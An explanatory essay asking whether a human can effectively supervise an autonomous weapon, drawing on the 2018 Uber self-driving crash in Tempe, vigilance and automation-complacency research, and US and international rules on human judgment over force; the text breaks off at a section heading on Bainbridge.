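# Can a Human Supervise an Autonomous Weapon? Evidence from Failures in Driving and Medicine

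## What is a weapon's supervisor supposed to do?

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. After a person launches it or switches it on, its sensors and software compare whatever they detect with a general profile of a target, such as the radar signal of an air-defence battery or the flight path of an incoming missile, and the weapon attacks when it finds a match. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, uses nearly the same definition. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) points out that the person who activates such a weapon therefore does not know which target it will strike, nor exactly when or where.

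Such weapons already existed in 2017, when researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted 154 weapon systems with some autonomy in targeting, 49 of which met the ICRC's definition. These mostly attacked missiles, aircraft, radars and other objects, often at sea or around military bases, where few civilians were at risk. The harder cases are weapons that would attack people or operate where civilians live.

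Critics object that killing a person calls for moral judgment, which software lacks. "Lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm," Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York said in a statement that appeared in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Governments usually answer that a supervisor, a person assigned to watch an automated system and correct or stop it, will supply that judgment while the machine provides speed. Whether this works depends largely on how people behave when a machine that is nearly always right goes wrong. Drivers and clinicians have faced that situation for years, and researchers have studied them far more closely than they have studied soldiers.

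### In the loop and on the loop

A human supervisor can be either in the loop or on the loop. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. For example, the software in some border sentry guns picks out a person approaching the perimeter, but the gun does not fire until a soldier authorises the shot. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a person stops it. A ship's air-defence gun in automatic mode detects, tracks and fires at incoming missiles while an operator watches and can switch it off. According to the ICRC, almost all autonomous weapons in service in 2019 had a person supervising them in real time, and none attacked people without human authorisation.

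If the supervisor does nothing, the sentry gun does not fire, while the air-defence gun goes ahead with every shot. The sentry gun's in-the-loop arrangement is therefore much safer, provided that the soldier actually checks before approving.

Strictly, a sentry gun that waits for permission is not an autonomous weapon, because it needs further human action. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, makes this distinction in setting American policy. The department classes a weapon as "semi-autonomous" if it engages only the individual targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. An "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon chooses and attacks targets on its own, but its operator can end the attack. The department also expects some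 weapons to have both modes, so the same gun could have a human in the loop at some times and on the loop at others.

Some targeting software doesn't control a weapon directly. It is a decision-support system, which recommends an action, such as striking a target or giving a treatment, for a person to accept or reject. The American military's Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, links operators to sensor feeds and algorithms to speed up their decisions. If such software marks the wrong building, no strike happens until somebody accepts the recommendation and a crew acts on it. The officer who accepts it is in much the same position as the soldier behind the sentry gun. Clinicians also decide whether to accept software's recommendations, so hospitals offer useful evidence about weapons.

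*Defining Autonomy*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, disputes the boundary. It argues that software should count as a weapon system in its own right if it combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when and what to strike. The dispute affects which rules apply to a product. It matters less for the person at the screen, who under either definition has to decide whether to trust the machine's choice of target.

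### What the supervisor has to judge

The laws of war set out what that decision must include at a minimum. The main rules appear in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that most states have joined. The United States has signed but not ratified it, though it accepts many of the same rules as binding custom.

The supervisor must first judge whether the target is a combatant. Attackers may not aim at civilians, who lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Appearance is a poor guide, since a farmer may carry a rifle and a fighter may wear civilian clothes. In a 2023 submission to the United Nations expert group on these weapons, the State of Palestine warned that a system "may associate all military-aged males with combatancy". The legal scholar Elliot Winter quotes the warning in JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning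 the Law That Governs Them*. To correct such an error, a supervisor needs evidence about the person other than the machine's label.

Even when the target is lawful, attackers must hold back if they expect harm to civilians that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. There is no formula for comparing the two. The judgment depends on the military value of destroying the target at that point in the battle, and an operator watching a video feed may know far less about that than the commander does.

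The protocol also forbids attacks on people who clearly show that they intend to surrender or who are too wounded or sick to defend themselves, so long as they attempt no hostile act and do not try to escape. A person can gain this protection within seconds, after the weapon has selected them, so a decision that was correct at launch may be wrong by impact. Attackers have a duty to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not lawful.

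Finally, an attacker who is unsure whether a person is a civilian must treat them as one. If a soldier with a rifle or a supervisor in the loop hesitates, no one fires, which is what the rule requires. But a supervisor on the loop who waits for a clearer picture has in effect allowed the attack, so uncertainty itself has to prompt them to intervene quickly and deliberately.

These rules are a minimum. A soldier may decline a lawful shot because the enemy in view poses no threat to anyone, and many people who favor a human supervisor want that kind of restraint as well as legal compliance. For weapons, real-time moral judgment means deciding during an attack whether this use of force against these people is justified, and having the power to stop it.

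Some lawyers doubt that anyone has to exercise such judgment during the attack. Tim McFarland of the University of Queensland, quoted by JURIST, finds nothing in the laws of war that necessarily rules out "a degree of reliance on machines". A commander who sends an anti-missile gun to sea, far from any civilian, has arguably made every judgment that matters before the gun fires. This seems right for empty sea, but it becomes less convincing as the time between activation and attack grows and as more people are nearby, because the facts the commander relied on can change and only someone watching can notice.

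### What supervision requires

The ICRC named three conditions for effective supervision of a system that acts on its own. The operator needs situational awareness (an accurate picture of what the system is doing and what surrounds it), enough time to intervene, and a communication link or physical controls for taking back control or shutting the system down. All three have to hold at once. For example, an operator who sees a mistake in time can't stop it if the radio link is jammed, and a working off switch doesn't help if the operator learns of the mistake only when the weapon hits.

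Meeting the conditions on paper does not guarantee effective supervision. The same ICRC document includes a warning that human-on-the-loop control is "not a panacea" because of problems in how people and machines work together. One is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output instead of checking it. Another is the "moral buffer", the psychological distance that a machine can put between a person and the harm that person permits. Even so, the ICRC treated supervision and the ability to deactivate the weapon as absolute minimum requirements.

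American policy covers some of what a supervisor needs. The Department of Defense calls for controls that trained operators can readily understand, with transparent feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These requirements help the operator understand the machine and intervene, but a status display may give the operator no information about the people in front of the weapon. The department also defines an operator-supervised weapon as one whose operator can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", but it does not specify how many seconds the operator must have.

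### What governments have promised

The best-known promise comes from the United States, where Directive 3000.09 requires the military to design its weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and the Pentagon reissued it in January 2023. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) says the directive's central phrase has "lacked a clear definition".

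Many people, including some in the military, believe the policy requires a person to approve every attack. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones for the Pentagon, said that a human had to be "within the decision cycle at some point to authorize the engagement". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* concludes that he "is simply wrong". The 2023 text supports this, since it provides for weapons that select and engage targets with no further input from the operator. The duty to exercise "appropriate" judgment covers commanders as well as operators, so that judgment may come earlier, in the decision to send the weapon at all. The American commitment is therefore weaker than a promise that a supervisor will judge each attack as it happens.

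The directive's wording may have changed during 2026. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. It is unclear whether the department met the early September deadline, and the 2023 wording remains the last confirmed version. A week after the order, Senator Gallego (2026) asked the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, in a letter what would limit the risks if a revision reduced human judgment over the use of force.

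Congress has meanwhile considered writing the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that repeats the phrase and specifies some of what it requires. According to the Arms Control Association, weapons would have to allow supervision by human operators and include methods of intervention and a fail-safe for manual control. They would also have to give operators adequate monitoring data and record how they selected targets. These requirements come closer to the ICRC's conditions than the directive's phrase does, although the condition about time is again the hardest to find.

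International wording is just as vague. States that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which the UN expert group meets, agreed in 2018 that human responsibility for decisions to use force "must be retained". The group's April 2026 report went further, stating that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" if the weapons are to comply with international law. JURIST attributes those words to the group's chair, and states had not necessarily endorsed them. The chair's summary lists measures such as a responsible chain of command, effects that users can anticipate, a defined area of operation and timely deactivation. Winter points out that it leaves open how far an operator should be able to intervene. Scholars' own proposals range from "sufficient time for deliberation" to direct control "at all times", which would require very different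 things of an operator. The group was preparing for a treaty conference in November 2026, and a growing number of states were calling for regulation or a ban.

### The argument against relying on a supervisor

All these formulas, vague as they are, assume that a person in a supervisory role can do the supervising. The case against that assumption has a simple form:

1. People who supervise reliable machines tend to stop watching, to react late, or to approve what the machine proposes without checking it.
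2. The supervisor of an autonomous weapon has the same job: to watch a machine that usually works and to step in on the rare occasion when it is about to do something wrong.
3. So the supervisor of an autonomous weapon will often fail when it matters.

Step 1 is an empirical claim, and the size of the effect matters a lot, because a supervisor who misses one error in fifty is a real safeguard, while one who misses half is not much of one. Step 2 is an analogy, and soldiers could be better or worse supervisors than a commuter in a car. They might be better because they train for the task, may work in crews and know that lives depend on them. They might be worse because an enemy is trying to deceive them and they often see only a narrow camera view. Even if both steps hold, they give a reason not to trust the supervisor as a moral safeguard, but they do not show whether soldiers without such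 weapons would make fewer mistakes.

The failures in step 1 are either omission errors or commission errors. An omission error is a failure to act because the machine gave no warning. For example, a family walks into the area a weapon is about to strike, and the software does not detect them. The supervisor could have seen them on the video feed but was relying on the software to raise an alarm, and lets the attack proceed. A commission error is following a machine's wrong recommendation, as when the software labels a man with a shovel as an armed fighter and the supervisor presses "approve". Omission errors are the main danger when the supervisor is on the loop, because the machine carries on unless the supervisor intervenes, while commission errors are the greater danger in the loop, where the machine needs the supervisor's approval.

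The evidence from driving is mostly about watching, and it comes from two kinds of car. The first is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Uber designed it to do all the driving itself and employed an operator to sit behind the wheel and take over if it made a mistake. The second is the car with driver assistance, sold to the public, which steers and controls its speed while the driver must watch the road at all times. The industry's scale of automation classes this as Level 2. The Uber operator's role is closer to that of a weapon's supervisor on the loop, because the machine was meant to work alone and the person was there to correct its errors. Someone using driver assistance is still formally the driver, so the match is looser, but many of these cars are on ordinary roads, and researchers can measure how their drivers behave over months instead of reconstructing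 one crash.

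## What happened in Tempe in 2018?

On the night of 18 March 2018, an SUV that Uber had fitted with its own self-driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to supervise the car, was in the driver's seat. She could have taken control at any moment by braking, steering or accelerating.

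Most of what is known about the crash comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB had unusually full records because the car had stored what its sensors detected and how its software interpreted it, and a camera had filmed Vasquez.

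Uber's software drove only on routes that the company had mapped, but on those routes it did all the driving, including lane changes, turns and stops at traffic lights. Vasquez was on the second lap of an 11.2-mile loop, and the car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. She was a human on the loop, because Uber's rules required her to watch the road and the system, keep her hands hovering above the wheel and a foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency.

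### The last six seconds

To avoid Herzberg, the car's software had to classify her and predict her path. It sorted objects detected by the car's cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) into vehicles, bicycles, pedestrians and "other". It then predicted each object's path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for that kind of object. A vehicle's goal, for example, was usually to keep travelling along its lane.

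The software failed to predict Herzberg's path because it discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the object's classification. A few successive positions would have shown that she was walking from the median towards the car's lane, but her classification kept changing, so the software kept treating her as a new object. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and it never classified her as a pedestrian.

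| Seconds before impact | The car | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Travels at about 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg about 350 feet ahead; software classes her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar detects an unknown object; software treats it as stationary | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Software switches to "vehicle", still stationary | Looking down |
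| 3.9 | Software predicts that the "vehicle" will travel along the next lane | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Classification flips several times between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Software switches to "bicycle" and treats it as stationary | Looking down |
| 2.5 | Software predicts that the "bicycle" will travel along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Software switches to "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
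| 1.2 | Software switches to "bicycle", directly in the car's path; it recognises an emergency and suppresses braking | Looking down |
| About 1 | Braking still suppressed | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Suppression ends; an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Software disengages | Turns the steering wheel |
| 0 | Car hits Herzberg at 39 mph | |
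| 0.7 after | | Brakes |

The car had lost a little speed before the emergency only because it was due to turn right at the next intersection.

### Why the car did not brake

Uber called the one-second delay "action suppression". The software counted a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about three quarters of what the car could manage on that road, or braking that came on very abruptly. During the delay, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for a way round it, and the operator could take over. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began. Uber told investigators that it was worried about false alarms, which could have made the car brake or swerve violently for no reason.

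After the one-second delay, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed if that could still prevent the collision. If it was too late, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe. The software was therefore working as designed when it sounded the alert 0.2 seconds before impact. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay might be reasonable in a system still under development, where false alarms are normal. It objected to combining the delay with a lack of hard braking once a crash had become unavoidable.

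Uber had also set Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, and its standard system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research, a British research organisation, restaged the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and the standard Volvo either missed the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

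With these protections gone or weakened, Uber's main defence in an emergency was Vasquez.

### What the operator was doing

Records from a streaming service show that Vasquez's account was playing a television show from 9:16 p.m. until 9:59 p.m., a minute after the crash. During the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds and came on the first lap, on the same stretch of road where the car later hit Herzberg. In roughly the last three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times.

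Vasquez told investigators that just before the crash she had been attending to the tablet operators used to communicate with the system, but the tablet's log recorded no alerts or touches at that time. LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* reports that her lawyers later said she was looking at a work messaging program on a company phone on her knee, while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. The camera did not film either phone's screen, and the streaming records cannot prove what she was watching. The NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her, but even by her lawyers' account she was not watching the road.

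About 19 minutes before the crash, the system sounded an alert because it was about to disengage, and Vasquez took the wheel three seconds later. As Herzberg crossed, the system gave no warning until 0.2 seconds before impact, and Vasquez, who was relying on it, made an omission error by doing nothing. A warning at the start of the one-second suppression period, 1.2 seconds before impact, would still have come too late, since she had needed three seconds to respond to the earlier alert. To help her, the system would have had to alert her before it could reliably identify what it was detecting.

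### Would an attentive operator have stopped in time?

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The range depends on when she would have come into view. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, 243 feet from where it hit her. A full stop took 2.1 seconds of maximum braking, which left a driver 1.9 seconds to hit the brakes. A driver who had spotted Herzberg as early as the radar did would have had 3.5 seconds, though people seldom look beyond their own lane in a curve.

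Visibility was better than it appears in the published video. Four nights later, police drove the same car towards the scene at 5 mph, and the officer at the wheel could make out a colleague in dark clothes, holding a bicycle, from 637 feet away. That officer was looking for a pedestrian, which makes one easier to spot.

Marc Green, a writer on human error who has served as an expert witness, thinks very few supervisors would have avoided Herzberg even if they had been looking at the road. His critique, *Death By Uber 4*, cites the poor light, her dark clothes, her approach from the side and the unlikely place where she crossed. He adds that people who passively monitor a reliable machine react more slowly than people who are driving.

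Green is right that the margin was thin. At worst, a supervisor had 1.9 seconds to see a dark figure, realize the car would not slow down, and brake as hard as possible. Uber also expected operators to step in only when a collision was imminent, not merely because the software had misclassified something, and this policy would have encouraged them to wait. But Green's conclusion that Vasquez's looking away "had no effect on the outcome" is a judgment rather than a measurement, and it seems too strong, because even late braking would have reduced the impact speed.

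### What Uber had arranged

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat in the driver's seat and watched the road, while the other used a laptop to track the car's path and note anything unusual. In September and October, about five months before the crash, the company merged the two jobs. It said a new tablet had made note-taking easy enough for one person, and that using single operators let it run more cars. The remaining operator sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and had no colleague to see what she missed or notice if she stopped watching.

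Uber could also have checked on its operators through the camera facing the driver's seat in every car. Its managers rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these checks caught 18 operators breaking the ban on mobile phones. The company's rules called for dismissal, but it fired only nine and retrained the rest. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

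The Uber division running the tests had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department and no dedicated safety manager. When Uber began testing in Arizona, the state's only rule about operating a self-driving car was that someone, inside it or elsewhere, should direct its movement if necessary. Having a person in the driver's seat met that rule, whether or not she was watching the road.

Uber stopped all road testing the day after the crash and resumed it nine months later, with several changes:

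- Two people rode in each car again.
- A new camera system sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor.
- The software no longer suppressed braking, and it braked even when it could only soften a crash.
- The software kept an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it, and allowed for pedestrians crossing mid-block.
- Volvo's emergency braking stayed on.
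- Nobody spent more than four hours of a shift in the driver's seat.

In Uber's simulation, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg. The NTSB said the second operator and the camera alerts only began to address the failures of oversight. It is hard to tell how well they worked, because at the time of the NTSB's report Uber was testing only on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph.

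### One person's choice or the job's design?

Some of the evidence supports reading the crash as one employee's misconduct. Uber had trained Vasquez for three weeks and told her not to use a phone. She was rested, and the NTSB called the 26.5-second glance a clear example of deliberate distraction. The show was playing before she reached a public road, so this was not a momentary lapse at the end of a long watch. A prosecutor told the court that she had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road.

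The other reading is that the job itself made this behaviour likely. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. The NTSB described her prolonged distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency", meaning that people monitor a machine too little because it seldom fails. It cited laboratory experiments and accidents in other industries to show that people are poor at watching reliable machines. The board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, called the crash "predictable and avoidable" in an added statement. He thought Uber had become complacent too, dropping the second person in the car because everything was going so well.

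These readings are compatible. Vasquez chose to look away, and she may have learned from 73 uneventful trips that looking away was safe. She started the show before the drive, which suggests she already expected that she would not need to intervene. Knowing what share of other operators did the same would help separate the two explanations. If most of them watched the road on every lap, her conduct was unusual, and better recruitment or discipline might have been enough. If many looked at their phones, replacing her would not have solved Uber's problem. The 18 violations are not enough to estimate that share, because Uber checked too rarely and kept records only of checks that found an infraction.

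The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the "probable cause" of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Arizona's lax supervision of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by methamphetamine.

Green finds this ranking inconsistent with the agency's own analysis. If inattention is the normal human response to such a job, he argues, the cause lies with the people who designed the job. He suspects that investigators single out whoever had the last chance to prevent an accident, and cites a review of 27 NTSB investigations in which the agency named a human as the cause 26 times. He also thinks that "automation complacency" explains nothing by itself, because it names the inattention and places the fault in the operator's mind.

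Part of this dispute is about words. The NTSB does not assign blame, by regulation, and "probable cause" can simply mean the last failure in a chain, but the public and the courts may not read it that way. Green's complaint about the label "complacency" also has some force, because calling Vasquez complacent adds little to the fact that she looked away. The concept is useful only if it predicts when people will stop watching, and testing that requires experiments in which researchers vary how often the machine fails.

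### Who bore the blame

Uber reached a civil settlement with Herzberg's family. In March 2019 Arizona prosecutors decided not to bring criminal charges against the company. Streetsblog USA's *Uber Got Off the Hook for Killing a Pedestrian* (2019) criticised the prosecutors' decision as a signal that technology firms could take serious risks with untested products and go unpunished.

Vasquez was the only person prosecutors charged. They charged her with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to Houck's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a student article in the Arizona State Law Journal. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The court could reduce the offence from a felony to a misdemeanor if she completed probation. One of her lawyers had asked for six months of unsupervised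 probation and argued that Uber shared the blame for sending her out without a second employee. "It was not a question of if but when it was going to happen," he said, according to LAist.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this pattern a "moral crumple zone". Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, defines the term as a case in which people misattribute responsibility to someone who had only limited control over the machine's behaviour. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, its human operator can similarly absorb the moral and legal responsibility, which protects the technology.

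Elish developed the idea before the Tempe crash, from older accidents. One was the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Ice blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to startled pilots, who stalled the aircraft. American news coverage focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew that the sensors could freeze and had begun to replace them. Elish sees the same focus on the human operator starting after the Tempe crash. Within days the police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver could face charges, while television stations replayed footage of Vasquez looking down.

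Elish acknowledges that the idea has limits. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the software and its manufacturer were blamed. The technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and investigators had worked on the problem for months before the press reported it.

Tempe fits the concept only in part. Vasquez could have braked at any time, and if the NTSB is right that an attentive operator would probably have prevented or softened the crash, she deserves some of the blame. But she had no say over Uber's decisions to suppress braking, disable the Volvo system and leave the passenger seat empty. The NTSB criticised Uber at length for those decisions, but only Vasquez received a criminal penalty.

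### What the crash can tell us about a weapon's supervisor

Investigators studied this drive because the supervisor failed, so it cannot show how often supervisors fail or how often Uber's operators prevented a collision. At least once, an operator steered away from an oncoming car but hit a parked one. Estimating the size of the effect therefore requires studies of many people.

Even a single case can disprove the assumption that a trained person with a working off switch is enough for supervision. The ICRC set three conditions for effective supervision. Of these, Vasquez had the controls and perhaps just enough time, but she was not aware of what was in front of her, and nobody was checking whether she was. A military that records only whether a qualified operator was on duty would miss the same failure.

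The crash exposed a problem in the car's design that does not depend on human psychology. The software kept changing its classification of Herzberg for more than four seconds, but the car showed none of that uncertainty to the operator who was supposed to catch its mistakes. A weapon could have the same problem if its software switched between "fighter" and "unknown" but displayed only the final label, or if it alerted its operator only when it was about to fire. The more a designer relies on a supervisor, the earlier the machine needs to show its uncertainty. Uber did the reverse, and it treated the operator's presence as a reason to do without other protections. An armed force could likewise accept weaker target recognition because someone is watching the screen.

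Other features of the crash may not apply to weapons. Vasquez worked alone at night on a route she had driven dozens of times. A weapon's crew may have several members, an officer in the room and a strict ban on personal phones, all of which should help. But braking for a false alarm usually does little harm, whereas an operator who wrongly stops an air-defence gun may let a missile through, and fear of that mistake could make supervisors hesitate.

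The task in Tempe was also much simpler than supervising a weapon that attacks people. Vasquez only had to see a woman in the road and brake, since the car obviously should not hit her. A weapon's supervisor has to notice the person and then judge whether the attack is lawful and justified. The crash is evidence only about the first of these tasks.

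## Why do people stop watching a machine that usually works?

The operator in Tempe was rested and trained, and her job was to watch the road, but she spent a third of the drive looking down. Psychologists have studied this kind of failure since the Second World War, when British radar crews missed more and more submarines the longer they watched.

### Mackworth's clock test

The crews flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching radar screens for the small blips of German submarines. They had extensive training and obvious reasons to try hard, as the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* points out. In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began investigating what was going wrong.

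Mackworth simulated the job in a laboratory. A 6-inch pointer moved in a circle over a plain white surface, one step each second. Twelve times in every 20 minutes it jumped two steps at once, and participants had to report these double jumps. In a two-hour session, their detection accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then declined more slowly. This decline in detecting rare signals as time on watch grows is called the vigilance decrement. Across many later experiments, at least half of the loss came in the first 15 minutes.

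*Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev) describes several remedies that Mackworth also tried. A 30-minute break after the first half hour restored performance completely. A warning that an aircraft was entering a "danger zone", where participants should expect more signals, had no effect. A telephone call after an hour, urging participants to try harder, sharply improved their detection. However, in *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of this research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) attribute that improvement to the interruption, because urging people to be especially attentive did not help. Telling participants how well they were doing did help. If they are right about the interruption, an order to stay alert is a weak safeguard, and an employer would do better to schedule breaks.

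### Failing to notice and declining to act

Someone who misses more errors late in a watch may have become worse at noticing them or less willing to act on a suspicion. Signal detection theory, which psychologists began applying to vigilance in the early 1960s, separates these possibilities. It distinguishes sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell a signal from noise, from the criterion, which is how much evidence the person needs before saying "signal".

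In an invented example, a supervisor watches a weapon choose targets and presses a stop button when a choice looks wrong. Stopping a wrong attack is a hit, and stopping a correct one is a false alarm. At the start of the watch, the supervisor stops 84 percent of wrong attacks and 16 percent of correct ones. An hour later, the figures are 69 percent and 7 percent.

Sensitivity and criterion are calculated by converting each percentage into a score, its position on a bell curve in standard deviations from the middle. Over the hour, the hit score falls from +1 (84 percent) to +0.5 (69 percent), and the false-alarm score falls from −1 (16 percent) to about −1.5 (7 percent). Sensitivity is the hit score minus the false-alarm score, which stays at 2. The criterion is minus half the sum of the two scores, which rises from 0 to 0.5. So the supervisor can tell the machine's right decisions from its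 wrong ones as well as before, but now needs more evidence before pressing the button.

The same fall in hits can have other causes, and only the false alarms help to tell them apart:

| What has happened to the supervisor | Hits | False alarms | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (start of watch) | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |
| Needs more evidence before acting | 69% | 7% | 2.0 | 0.5 |
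| Is worse at telling right from wrong | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Is looking elsewhere 18% of the time | 69% | 13% | 1.6 | 0.3 |

The last row can mislead researchers because a supervisor who looks away part of the time seems to have lost sensitivity and raised their criterion, even though both stay the same while they are looking.

Each cause needs a different remedy. If supervisors have become too hesitant to intervene, commanders can make clear that they will forgive needless stops, and accept that there will be more of them. This would do little for supervisors who can no longer tell a wrong target from a right one. They need a clearer display or a rest. Supervisors who are looking elsewhere need something to draw their eyes back, such as the chime Uber added after the crash.

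Researchers have argued for 60 years over which cause matters most. A 1977 review found that people almost always became more cautious during a watch, while a loss of sensitivity was less common. In 1995 See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions and found that sensitivity fell in the great majority of them. Thomson and colleagues later objected that participants in these experiments give very few false alarms. When the false alarm rate is already near zero, extra caution can reduce only the hits, and that drop shows up in the formula as lost sensitivity.

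Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* that recent work has favoured caution and lapses of attention over lost sensitivity as explanations for the decline in vigilance. Klein and Feltmate still think it would be wrong to rule out a loss of sensitivity for every kind of task.

The growing caution may even be reasonable. Participants seem to start by overestimating how often signals will come, then say "signal" less often as they learn the true rate. That reduces total mistakes, but it is a bad policy if missing a signal is much worse than a false alarm, as it would be when the signal is a weapon about to hit a family.

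### The rarer the error, the easier it is to miss

The vigilance decrement concerns time on watch, but people also miss more targets when targets are rare, even in a short task. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target and varied how many of the images contained one. People missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one and 30 percent when 1 percent did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

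Expertise does not remove the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and airport security officers, as well as in drivers looking for hazards. Real targets can also be rarer than those in Wolfe's experiment. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the rate at well below 1 percent in cancer screening and baggage checks.

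Because of this effect, improving a weapon weakens the case for relying on a person to catch its remaining errors. Suppose a weapon chooses 1,000 targets and its supervisor misses errors at the rates Wolfe found. If half of the choices are wrong, the supervisor misses 35 of the 500 errors. If 1 percent are wrong, the supervisor misses 3 of 10. The better weapon is far safer overall, but its supervisor catches only 70 percent of its errors instead of 93 percent.

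### Testing for complacency

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992), a report for the US Navy by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, describes an experiment to find out when automation complacency sets in.

Researchers gave 24 adults a simple flight simulation on a computer. The participants steered with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while software watched four gauges and corrected any faults. Sixteen faults occurred every 10 minutes. When the software missed one, the participant had 10 seconds to notice and press a key. The researchers told participants that the software was imperfect and that they had to catch what it missed.

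One group used software with constant reliability, which caught 14 of the 16 faults for some participants and 9 of the 16 for others. For the other group, the software switched between those two levels every 10 minutes. The people with the variable software were soon catching more than 80 percent of the faults it missed, while the people with the constant software did much worse throughout. When the researchers turned the software off for the last 20 minutes, the people who had used the constant software improved but never caught up.

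People whose software was consistent failed to check it, and it made no difference whether the software caught 9 faults in 16 or 14. The researchers had predicted that consistency would matter, because people form a fixed opinion of a machine early on and then stop questioning it. Their result suggests that people can become complacent about even an unreliable machine if it behaves the same way for long enough.

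Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the same pattern in two experiments with 40 people, with the difference emerging after about 20 minutes. But when people had only the gauges to watch, they caught the software's failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. Having other work to do was therefore part of the cause. This is evidence against Uber's decision to give one operator the jobs of two, and it matters for any weapon's supervisor who also has to answer a radio or follow several video feeds.

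The experiments are limited evidence about complacency. The researchers told participants to concentrate on steering and fuel, so some of the neglect came from following instructions. The software also failed far more often than any weapon an army would be likely to accept. The 1992 report suggests that complacency might be a problem at 99 percent reliability too, but the researchers did not test that.

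### Bainbridge's "impossible task"

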